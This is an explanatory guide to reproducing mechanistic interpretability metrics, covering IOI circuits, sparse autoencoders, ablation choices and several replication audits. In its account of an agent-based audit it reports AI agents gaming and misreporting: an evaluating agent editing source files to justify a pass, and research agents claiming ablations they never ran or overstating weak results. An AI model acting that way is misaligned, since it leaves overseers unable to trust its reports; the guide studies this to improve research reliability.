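# Documentation Standards for Reproducible Interpretability Metrics

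## What is an interpretability metric, and what does it mean to reproduce one?

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they get from an input to an output. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine the numbers a network computes along the way and try to describe the procedure it carries out. An interpretability metric is a score for such a description. It might measure how much of the network's behaviour remains when researchers switch off every part that the description leaves out.

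The field has no agreed set of interpretability metrics. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that different methods use incompatible metrics, that many techniques vary a good deal with seemingly irrelevant factors, and that papers often underreport reproducibility.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from a token's vector and adds it to that vector. After any layer, the vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and all the updates so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

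Two kinds of component do the adding: attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, so what the model computes at the end of a sentence can depend on a name near its start. MLPs transform the information at each position separately. Normalization steps rescale the vectors between components. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at any one of these internal points. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

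### Two running examples

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" should continue with "Mary". The indirect object identification (IOI) task is to pick the person who receives something over the person who gives it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this task. According to the paper, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other, and 26 attention heads do most of this computation. These heads form a circuit, which is a subset of a model's components and connections that is said to carry out one behaviour.

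IOI has since become one of the most studied tasks in the field, but it is hard to look up how often GPT-2 small gets the answer right because papers test this in different ways. Wang and colleagues checked whether the model gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, had the model generate its most probable continuation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, had it generate three tokens and compared the first word with the right name.

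| Source | Prompts | What the score counts | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | over 100,000 | right name scores above the wrong name | 99.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | over 100,000 | average probability of the right name | 49% |
| Mueller and colleagues | public test set | most probable continuation is the right name | 92% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300 | first word of the continuation matches exactly | 79.7% |

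These figures may all be correct. Ranking the correct name above the other name is easier than ranking it above the whole vocabulary, since a model can give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and still rank "the" above both. The prompts also affect accuracy. In 45 of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 300 sentences, the object being given is "the keys", and GPT-2 small failed 42 of those, compared with 19 of the other 255. Without the keys sentences, its accuracy would be 92.5%, close to the figure from Mueller and colleagues, though the two sets of sentences differ in other ways and the match may be luck. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their 79.7% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but "accuracy on IOI" has no fixed meaning, so the results may not be comparable.

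The other example is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for units that are easier to interpret. An SAE is a small extra network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and most latents are inactive on any given token. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. A lot of later work uses the SAEs that read the residual stream at layer 12.

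"The layer 12 SAE of Gemma-2-2B" could refer to any of dozens of SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues count layers from zero, so their layer 12 is the thirteenth. They read the residual stream after that layer's MLP adds its update. They trained dictionaries of seven sizes there, from about 16,000 latents to about a million, and released each size at several levels of sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, then trained their own SAEs on the same layer, with seven designs and three dictionary sizes.

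### The main families of metric

Circuit faithfulness measures how closely a circuit alone reproduces what the full model does on a task. To test it, researchers leave the circuit running and replace all other activations with values that carry no useful information, which is called ablation. Wang and colleagues used averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names. They then compared the circuit and the full model by logit difference (the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one). The full model averaged 3.56, and the 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of that, which they also reported as 87% of the model's performance.

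Mueller and colleagues object that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc and use it for two different purposes. Some want to find the parts of a model that help it do a task, while others want to find every part that has an effect, including harmful ones. GPT-2 small, for example, has heads that push against the right name. A circuit without those heads may do the task better than the whole model, which is a success for the first purpose but an error for the second. Their benchmark therefore splits faithfulness into two scores, one for performance and one for distance from the full model. Even when the purpose is settled, small, reasonable-looking changes in method often shift the result significantly, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024).

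Researchers usually score SAEs on L0 and loss recovered. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a low L0 means a sparse description. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's ability to predict text remains when researchers replace the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it. On the scale Karvonen and colleagues use, 1 is the untouched model and 0 is the model with that activation set to zero. Each score means little without the other, because reconstruction gets easier as more latents are active. Even together, the two scores are not enough to judge an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every activation its own latent and reach an L0 of 1 with perfect reconstruction, without helping anyone understand the model. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable measure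 of SAE quality.

An automated interpretability score is meant to measure whether a person could understand a latent. A language model reads texts on which the latent is active and writes a short description of it. Then, using only that description, the model predicts which new texts will activate the latent, and its accuracy is the score. The score therefore depends on the language model as well as on the latent.

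Probe accuracy is an older and simpler metric. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the activations, such as a word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Karvonen and colleagues adapt the method to SAEs by restricting the probe to a handful of latents, often just one. High accuracy then suggests that the SAE has concentrated a concept in those few latents.

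Input attribution methods estimate how much each input word contributed to the output. Researchers test them by deleting words. Comprehensiveness measures whether the output changes quickly when they delete the words rated important first, and sufficiency measures whether it barely changes when they start with the words rated unimportant. Papers call these measures "faithfulness" too, although they involve no circuit and their values are unrelated to the 87% above.

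### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.46 between the IOI circuit and the full model. If they run their own code again, they repeat the measurement. Another team reproduces the score if it uses the same model, sentences and written method and gets 0.46 within a tolerance stated in advance. A replication, unlike a reproduction, can succeed with a different number, because it tests whether a circuit of this kind still accounts for the behaviour. The team might write its own code, generate new sentences or use another model.

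In 2020, ACM, the main professional society for computing, swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in the badges it awards to papers, to match other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A "replicated" badge from early 2020 is therefore equivalent to a "reproduced" badge from that summer. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) ties replication to new data, whereas ACM ties it to independently built code and materials. Within interpretability, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a further sense in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, counting an interpretation as reproducible only if it still holds on inputs unlike the training data. In their hypothetical example, a translation model is trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to male doctors could stand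 for "doctor" or for "male", and re-running the analysis on the same data cannot show which.

In many cases, the National Academies expect a reproduction's results to match the original's almost bit for bit, but results in language research have varied more. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) collected eight measurements of one system that grades essays by language learners. Four came from conditions as close to identical as the teams could manage, yet they ranged from 0.680 to 0.726, a gap that would count as an impressive improvement in many papers. One researcher got 0.680 on a Mac and 0.722 inside a packaged software environment, with the same code and random seed.

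Belz's solution is to borrow from metrology, the science of measurement, which treats repeatability and reproducibility as properties of measurements made under stated conditions. Her example is an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. Seven weighings gave values from 87.2 to 92 grams, mostly because conservators cleaned off dirt and corrosion in 1991. A list of the weights alone would not show that the ring itself had changed.

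Reliability is how little a score changes when someone measures the same thing again, though even a perfectly reliable score can be misleading. Software can reduce reliability, as in Belz's case, and so can the choice of random seed.

### When a reproducible number measures the wrong thing

A score is valid if it tracks the property it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea of validity for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to tests of language models. Interpretability metrics have much the same problem, because nobody has a real model's true circuit to compare the results with.

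Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small with a cruder one that left out several groups of heads. The cruder circuit's logit difference came within about 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. Even if every team that repeated the test got the same two numbers, the cruder circuit would score better on faithfulness despite being the worse account of the model.

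The reason is that the crude circuit omits the model's backup heads. GPT-2 small has three heads that normally copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads began to do the copying. Without these backups, the circuit loses much more of its performance than the full model does when the same heads are knocked out. So the gap of 0.1 accurately measures how well the two agree while both are intact, but it doesn't show whether the circuit includes all the parts that the model uses.

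The careful circuit did better than the crude one when the researchers chose heads to knock out at random or by group, but not when they searched for the most damaging combinations. In that search, the careful circuit's gap from the model reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, and the crude circuit did about as badly. Re-running the original faithfulness test would not have revealed any of this.

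### What a metric specification is for

A metric specification is a written record of everything another team needs to recompute an interpretability score and interpret it correctly. How much it should include depends on how people will use the score, and there are three common uses.

Recomputation is the least demanding kind of reproduction, but even it requires more detail than a phrase like "a circuit of 26 heads" provides. In Wang and colleagues' work, the circuit consists of heads at particular token positions, so a head can belong to the circuit at one word but not at the next. The replacement values are averages computed separately for each sentence template. Averaging over all templates together would be a different test, because a given position holds a verb in one template and a name in another.

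Comparing methods on one model requires more, since everything except the method has to stay the same. For every test sentence, Mueller and colleagues fix the altered sentence that supplies the replacement activations. They explain that if the alteration swaps one name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is not quite the same as producing the right name. Even with complete records, the results of two SAE papers may not be comparable. If one reports loss recovered at an L0 of 30 and the other at an L0 of 150, readers can recompute both numbers but can't tell from them which SAE design is better. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise training each design at a range of sparsities, with L0 from 20 to 200, before comparing them.

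Comparison across models is the hardest of the three, and *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows why with two toy models. Each outputs a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. An input's true importance is its weight, so a perfect attribution is available for both models. Comprehensiveness is the average loss of output as inputs are deleted one by one, starting with the most important. The cumulative losses are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for the first model, which average 0.75, and 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for the second, which average 0.90. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, but the scores differ because the second model concentrates its weight on fewer inputs.

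The effect is large in real models. On the same dataset, Edin and colleagues found one model whose highest attainable score averaged 0.3 and another where it averaged 0.8. A score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. They also found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compared such scores across models. With perfect records of data, code and seeds, another team could recompute every number in those studies, but the comparisons would still be unreliable without each model's attainable range.

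## What has happened when people tried to repeat interpretability results?

Few people have tried to repeat interpretability results, and the attempts that go wrong do so for four main reasons. Sometimes information is missing, such as a file or the definition of a baseline. Sometimes the code differs from the paper's description. Some results hold only under particular settings. Sometimes the measurement is fine, but the researchers claim more than it supports. Several attempts have succeeded, even though the teams had no access to the original model.

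### An audit of thirty projects

In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues had an AI agent re-run thirty pieces of mechanistic interpretability research. In ten of them, another AI agent had tried to replicate a known result, such as the IOI circuit. Ten more were open-ended agent projects on questions like how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories that human researchers had released with their papers.

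The evaluating agent, MechEvalAgent, runs on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. To test whether a result reproduces, it re-runs the experiment from the plan and the code in a fresh session, without access to the original report, so it cannot copy the published numbers. A separate agent then compares the old and new results. The verdicts are yes-or-no answers to a 23-item checklist, which includes whether each block of code runs without error, whether another person could rebuild the software environment, whether the conclusions match the recorded results, and whether the new numbers fall within 5% of the old ones. Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and passed an item only if it passed all three.

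Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item. This doesn't mean that 90% of results failed to reproduce, because the items also cover code quality, and a project can fail for repeating a block of code instead of reusing a function. Code errors also count, although research agents often fixed them in the next block. The three-run rule raises the figure further. Separate items cover coherence, meaning whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together, and 80% of projects failed at least one of these. The most common coherence problem was the lack of any error bar or statistical test. All twenty agent projects and four of the ten human projects failed that item.

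Human experts worked through the same checklist and found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. It took about an hour on a human-written repository, while the experts took 3.35 hours on average. An appendix gives the average number of issues per project that only the agent found, but these averages add up to about 137 over the thirty projects instead of 51. The agent and the experts together found 138, so the averages may cover all the issues that either found.

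Bai and colleagues also tested two versions of the agent that couldn't run code. One read only the final report, and the other read the code. Agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to an average of about 45%, which is worse than tossing a coin for each item. Both versions marked too many items as failed, especially those that depend on running the code.

The 80% agreement is less impressive because roughly three quarters of the items passed, so an evaluator that passed everything would also agree with the experts fairly often. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them judged each project, so the study did not measure how often two experts would agree. They rated the agent's explanations above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its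 access.

### What went wrong in individual projects

One research agent studied how a model predicts acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". It reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in its re-run, and the difference appeared in all three evaluations. The instructions called for scoring the whole dataset, but the code had scored only the first 20 examples, with no note of this, and the human expert noticed nothing wrong.

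The code differed from its description, and the error happened to make the circuit look worse than it was. The size of the gap alone would have been weak evidence of a mistake, because the highest and lowest of Belz's repeat measurements of one essay-grading system would also fail a 5% test. The line of code that selected 20 examples confirmed the mistake.

Agents also described experiments they never ran. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of the project, reports that a research agent claimed to have done ablation studies when its code contained none. The human experts caught a similar mismatch in a project on multilingual instructions, where the agent reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as an average over the full task, although the value came from translation alone.

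The human-written repositories had more ordinary problems. Gandikota and colleagues' 2024 paper on erasing concepts from language models reports a probing analysis and tests against attacks, but MechEvalAgent found no code for either in the repository. Another team could still try to write that code from the paper, but could not check what the original code did. A repository by Prakash and colleagues, who study how models track characters' beliefs, contained a notebook that would not open because its file lacked closing braces, which might take minutes to fix.

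A setting can change without anyone choosing it. In a project on uncertainty, the experts criticised the agent for moving to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason, but the code switched to that model only if another one failed to load. A second team with a better-configured machine could run the same code and measure a different network.

Other projects recorded their results correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. An agent replicating the IOI work reported that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, compared with 87% for Wang and colleagues' original circuit. The negative value means that the circuit on average slightly favoured the wrong name, while the full model favours the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion. In another project, on unanswerable questions,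 removing the supposed circuit had 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, but the agent still claimed that the circuit was important.

### Two explanations of the same small network

Human researchers can also reach incompatible conclusions from the same experiment. The best-documented dispute concerns networks, much smaller than a language model, that are trained to combine permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, and applying one after another always gives a permutation, which the network must identify. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) reuses this setup and trains the network on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs, leaving it to work out the other 8,640.

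Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that these networks learn a matrix for each permutation and in effect multiply the matrices. The matrices form a representation, which means that multiplying two of them gives the matrix for the combined permutation.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the setup for permutations of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. Almost every neuron's response to a permutation depended on which batch, or coset, the permutation belonged to. For example, sorting the 120 permutations of five objects by which object comes first gives five cosets of 24. In one of their examples, each of the two permutations being combined contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a neuron, depending on its coset. The two contributions cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs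 to one particular coset. With 25 types of neuron, one for each pairing of an object with a position, the network can identify any of the 120 permutations.

Stander and colleagues measured this pattern by adding up the variance of a neuron's input within each coset and dividing the sum by the variance over all permutations. A score of 0 means that the neuron's input is the same for every member of a given coset. A neuron whose input is unrelated to the cosets would score about 5 if there are five cosets and about 2 if there are two, so a score of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing the number of cosets.

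Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices in the network shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors. In their main example there are five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and every permutation's matrix merely swaps them around. One half of a neuron's input is

*w*(*x*) = *b*ᵀ*ρ*(*x*)*a*

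where *x* is a permutation, *ρ*(*x*) is its matrix, *b* is one of the five vectors and *a* is a fixed direction. Applying the transposed matrix to *b* always gives another of the five vectors. The neuron therefore measures one of five vectors along one direction, and it can take at most five values, one for each coset.

The same neuron can therefore be built from a representation and be constant on cosets. Evidence for one pattern is not evidence against the other, so repeating both teams' measurements more carefully would not have settled the dispute. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the two explanations as partly correct but incomparable because of inconsistent methods. Stander and colleagues could still rebuild the experiment precisely from its record, but the two teams had no common test that either explanation could fail.

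Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network and an explanation of it, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The program first uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network. It then calculates the margin by which the right answer beats every wrong answer in that version, and how far the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. A false explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy but can't raise it above the true accuracy. The program must also run faster than trying every input, since that would need no explanation.

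For permutations of five objects, their explanation let them guarantee a network's accuracy three times faster than trying every input. The guaranteed accuracy was at least 95% for only 45% of the networks they trained, so the explanation is still incomplete. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The test would be hard to use on a language model, because nobody can write down the right answer for every input. However, it scores competing explanations on the same scale, which neither of the earlier measurements did.

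### Repeating Anthropic's results on open models

Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so outside teams cannot reproduce its measurements. They can only replicate the findings on other models. Several have done so, with a fair amount of success.

One set of replications concerns emotion vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that represent emotions. Researchers had found that the main way these vectors differ in Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlates with how pleasant the emotion is, at 0.81. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open models. The lower figure would fail Bai and colleagues' 5% test, but that test is for reproduction, not replication. Each peak is the highest value across all layers, so it probably overstates the correlation at a typical layer.

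A personal blog post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, reports a similar success on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. The post gives a pass mark beside each result. The matching emotion had to rank first in at least 8 of 12 cases, and it did in 9. Llama's similarity scores were larger than Claude's. Checking which emotion ranks first, as the post does, is a safer comparison than using the raw scores alone, which might suggest that Llama represents emotions more strongly.

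Another set of replications follows a 2025 paper by Lindsey at Anthropic on whether models can detect and control their internal states. In one experiment, Lindsey told Claude models to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The word's vector was more present in the activations when the model was told to think about the word. Participants in the Second Look Fellowship, a programme for replicating AI safety research, repeated this experiment in *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*. They tested 14 open models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters and found the effect in every one.

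Lindsey had used unrelated words as a baseline in some of the figures, but the fellows could not tell exactly how, so they made their own baseline from words such as "umbrella". The results for Google's Gemma 3 models were very noisy at first because a few extremely large values in the residual stream dominated the similarity scores. Subtracting an average activation fixed this, and the other models did not need the correction. A team that tested only Gemma 3 and followed the original recipe might well have reported a failure.

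Lindsey had also observed that less capable Claude models showed a bigger difference between the "think" and "don't think" instructions. The fellows found no clear trend with size in the open models. To compare models, they had to rescale the differences, dividing each word's difference by its spread across 50 sentences. They also searched for the peak at the same 19 relative depths in every model, since a model with more layers would otherwise have more chances to produce a high peak. The effect replicated well, but the fellows doubt that it involves any awareness. They suspect a simpler mechanism, in which the instruction marks some tokens as worth attending to, because models with under a billion parameters also show the effect.

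Results from another of Lindsey's experiments are more mixed. In this experiment, researchers add a concept's vector to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, found that Llama 3.1 8B named the concept 20% of the time, the same rate Anthropic had reported for Claude. There is no particular reason to expect a much smaller model to match Claude's rate, so the exact agreement may be luck. Performance collapsed when Hahami and colleagues changed the task slightly, for instance by asking the model to pick the concept from a list.

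*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success under Lindsey's strict criterion on the largest model of the same family, even after a search over layers and injection strengths. One possible explanation is that large open models can detect that something is unusual but cannot identify it, which a looser criterion would count as a partial success.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in procedure. In the discussion under *Introspection or entropy*, a post that re-examines these experiments, one participant points out that of two teams with conflicting results, only one had left the injected vector switched on while the model wrote its answer. The discussion also raises a problem with measuring the effect as a change in the probability of "yes". Suppose the injection raises the logit of "yes" by 2 relative to "no". If the model starts at 50%, the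 probability rises to 88%, but if it starts at 0.1%, it rises only to 0.7%. A control question with an obvious answer can therefore seem unaffected even when the injection has shifted its logits just as much. Reporting the logits as well as the probabilities would reveal the shift.

### Which of these failures could documentation have prevented?

The table groups the main cases by cause, though some fit under more than one. The last column is a judgement about what fuller documentation would have changed.

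| Case | Main cause | Would a fuller record have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No code for the probing and attack tests | information missing | yes |
| Notebook that would not open | information missing | yes, if someone had checked the files |
| Unclear baseline in Lindsey's figures | information missing | yes |
| Correlation of 0.66 that became 0.72 | code differs from description | only if it listed what the code actually scored |
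| Ablations that an agent never ran | code differs from description | no |
| Noisy scores on Gemma 3 | result depends on settings | partly |
| Injected vector left on during the answer | result depends on settings | partly |
| Introspection that fails on a multiple-choice task | claim wider than evidence | no |
| IOI circuit that kept −4.2% | claim wider than evidence | no |
| Dispute over permutation networks | claim wider than evidence | no |

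Missing information is the easiest cause to fix. Researchers can publish a missing baseline or test script, and someone outside the project would find most of the gaps by trying to repeat the work. Second Look Research, the group behind the fellowship, does roughly this. Its founding statement, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, proposes writing the code from scratch, exactly as the paper describes, and checking whether the results match. Whenever the replicators have to guess, the paper has left something out.

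A more detailed description may not help when the code differs from it. The acronym project already had clear instructions to use the full dataset, and a longer report by the same agent might have repeated them. It would have been more useful for the code to output the number of examples it scored next to the correlation, since that number would have been 20 regardless of what the agent wrote in the report. The agent that invented its ablations had no such number to output, and only a check of the code could show that they were made up.

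Recording the settings lets another team obtain the same score, but it does not make the finding less fragile. A well-known example is the IOI circuit, whose faithfulness depends on how researchers do the ablation. If the two introspection teams had both stated when they switched the injected vector off, readers would have known straight away that the results were not in conflict. To learn which version is the better test of introspection, someone would still have to run both on the same model.

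A complete record helps least with claims that go beyond their evidence, though it makes them easier to catch. Anyone could read the −4.2% in the agent's own output. In the permutation dispute, good documentation allowed a second team to rebuild the experiment and discover the disagreement, but resolving it required a new kind of test.

These cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each cause is. Bai and colleagues picked projects to cover a range of situations, and Second Look Research prefers papers that are influential or that seem unlikely to replicate. Even so, Second Look Research expects most of its replications to find that everything works, with at most a couple of very minor issues. A replication can also fail because the replicators made a mistake, and the group committed in its founding statement to contacting the original authors when such a mistake seems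 possible.

Many of these results are also hard to find. Several of the replications on open models exist only as blog or forum posts, which readers of the original paper may never see. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and small corrections, and attach them to the relevant claims. They have not yet gathered users for it, and they acknowledge that researchers currently get little credit for this kind of work.

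## What must be recorded about the layer measured and the change made to it?

To recompute a circuit score or an SAE score, another team must know exactly which activations the researchers read or replaced, and what they substituted for any they removed. A layer number and the word "ablated" don't specify either of these.

### Naming the site

Many papers refer to "layer 12" of Gemma-2-2B, but the vector a researcher gets for that number depends on the software. Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard library for loading open models, can return a list of activations called `hidden_states`. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the list begins with the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, so `hidden_states[12]` is the output of the twelfth layer. TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, counts layers from zero, as Lieberum and colleagues do, so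 its layer 12 is the thirteenth layer. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives separate names to the residual stream before a layer, after the layer's attention, and after the whole layer. Dumas's *nnterp* (2025) presents another library, which uses the same layer names for every model.

| Request | Residual stream returned | Layers completed |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs, layer 12 | leaving layer 12, counted from zero | 13 |
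| TransformerLens, `blocks.12.hook_out` (older name `hook_resid_post`) | leaving layer 12 | 13 |
| Dumas, `layers_output[12]` | leaving layer 12 | 13 |
| TransformerLens, `blocks.12.hook_in` (older name `hook_resid_pre`) | entering layer 12 | 12 |
| Hugging Face, `hidden_states[12]` | entering layer 12 | 12 |
| TransformerLens, `blocks.12.attn.hook_out` | inside layer 12, after attention | 12 and part of the next |

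An SAE trained on the output of layer 12 would accept `hidden_states[12]` without an error, because the vectors have the same length, but its input would come from one layer too early. The name in the last row of the table is also easy to misread. The documentation uses it for the residual stream after attention, but it could just as well mean attention's update before the model adds it to the residual stream.

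Normalization causes a similar problem. Most transformers rescale a copy of the residual stream before attention and again before the MLP, so "the input to the MLP" could mean the vector before or after rescaling. Hugging Face also warns that the last entry of `hidden_states` may not match the final state returned separately, because some models normalize the final state before returning it.

It is safer to record token positions by role as well as by number. In the IOI sentence, "the second mention of John" still identifies the right token if someone adds a BOS token at the start, which shifts every index by one.

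The model's name may not be specific enough either. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. By that definition, the name "Pythia-160M", from a family of open research models, covers many instances. Trott tested nine versions with different random seeds, each at 16 points in training. Another version was trained on deduplicated data. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, chose the standard version because the deduplicated models did worse on their task. A specification therefore needs the exact repository, revision and training checkpoint.

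The record also needs the software version. Starting with version 4.54 of Transformers, Qwen and Llama layers returned an array instead of a tuple containing one. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. For example, code that took the first element of the tuple would instead take the output for the first text in the batch. Libraries that reimplement a model can also introduce small numerical differences, and some process the weights when loading them.

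Publishing a few activation values for one fixed sentence would be an easy safeguard. Anyone who obtained the same values would know they had the right site, even if it had a different name in their library.

### Six choices in a circuit ablation

Researchers who change activations as well as read them have more to record. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a circuit ablation in terms of six choices.

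| Choice | What it settles | Wang and colleagues' IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | whether the model's parts are layers, heads and MLPs, neurons or SAE latents | attention heads |
| Component | whether to replace a part's whole output (a node), one connection between two parts (an edge) or a full path from input to output (a branch) | nodes |
| Replacement value | zero, a mean, an activation from another input, or noise | mean |
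| Token positions | all of them, or only those the circuit specifies | specific positions |
| Direction | whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one | destroy |
| Set | whether to change the circuit or everything outside it | everything outside |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two made all six choices the same way. Mistakes are easy even with this scheme. According to the comparison table, Heimersheim and Janiak, who studied how a small model completes Python documentation, restored normal activations to their circuit. According to the appendix, they ablated everything outside it, which is a different test.

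Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can change what one part contributes to one later reader while leaving it intact for all the others. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, writes the input to a reader *r* as

*x*ᵣ = Σ [*z* · *a* + (1 − *z*) · *ã*]

where the sum runs over all earlier parts. For each of them, *a* is its output on the real sentence, *ã* is its output on a corrupted sentence, and *z* is 1 if the circuit includes the edge to *r* and 0 if it does not. Before removing anything, Senthil Kumar checked that the model with all edges included gave the same logits as the original to within 0.06%.

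Granularity affects even the size of a circuit. Senthil Kumar counts 2,041 possible edges in GPT-2 small, while Bayat Makou and colleagues count 11,467 in Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads. By my calculation, nearly all of the difference comes from whether the twelve heads in a layer share one input or have one each. A circuit with "5% of the edges" would have about 100 edges by the first count and about 570 by the second.

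The direction of the change and the set of components changed together determine what the test measures. In a normal run, researchers can ablate the circuit and check that performance collapses, or ablate everything else and check that performance survives. In a run on a corrupted sentence, they can restore the circuit's normal activations and check that the right answer comes back, or restore everything else and check that it does not. These tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads can do a job alone, ablating one changes little, but restoring one is enough to bring the answer back. Miller and colleagues point out that when researchers restore a circuit in a corrupted run, the restored signal can leak through edges outside the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit in a normal run prevents this.

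### What replaces the activation

Suppose researchers want to ablate one attention head while GPT-2 small processes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for".

For zero ablation, researchers run the model on the sentence, replace the head's output with zeros, and compute the later layers from the changed output.

To mean-ablate an attention head, researchers run the model on a set of reference sentences and average the head's outputs. They then run the model on the original sentence with that average in place of the head's output.

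Resample ablation replaces the head's output in the run on the original sentence with its saved output from a single related sentence, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This is also called activation patching.

For noise ablation, they add random numbers to the token embeddings of the original sentence, run the model on the result and save the head's output. They then insert that output into a normal run.

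Replacing a head's output with zeros removes everything the head contributes, including information shared by every sentence of this kind, such as the fact that a name should come next. Replacing it with a mean or resampled activation keeps whatever the reference sentences have in common with the original and removes only what varies. The choice of reference sentences therefore affects what the ablation tests. If the sentences all share a template, the ablation cannot show which heads recognise the template.

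Replacing activations with zeros or noise can also push a model far from the activations it normally handles, so a drop in performance may only mean that the later layers received unusual input. Using the mean is usually milder, but the mean can also be an unusual value. If a head outputs +2 on half the sentences and −2 on the rest, its mean is 0, which it never produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) relies on mean ablation but reports that its circuits found it much harder to pass even one part of a stricter test, causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing swaps in activations from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the researchers' explanation is right.

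Resampling can add misleading information as well as remove useful information. In a task studied by Nanda and colleagues, a model says whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues ablated the whole model with means, it scored about 33%, no better than guessing. With resampling it scored 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport and carried information about that sport. The proposed circuit also scored 0% under resampling. This result does not refute Nanda and colleagues' findings, because they were only trying to find where the model recalls the fact.

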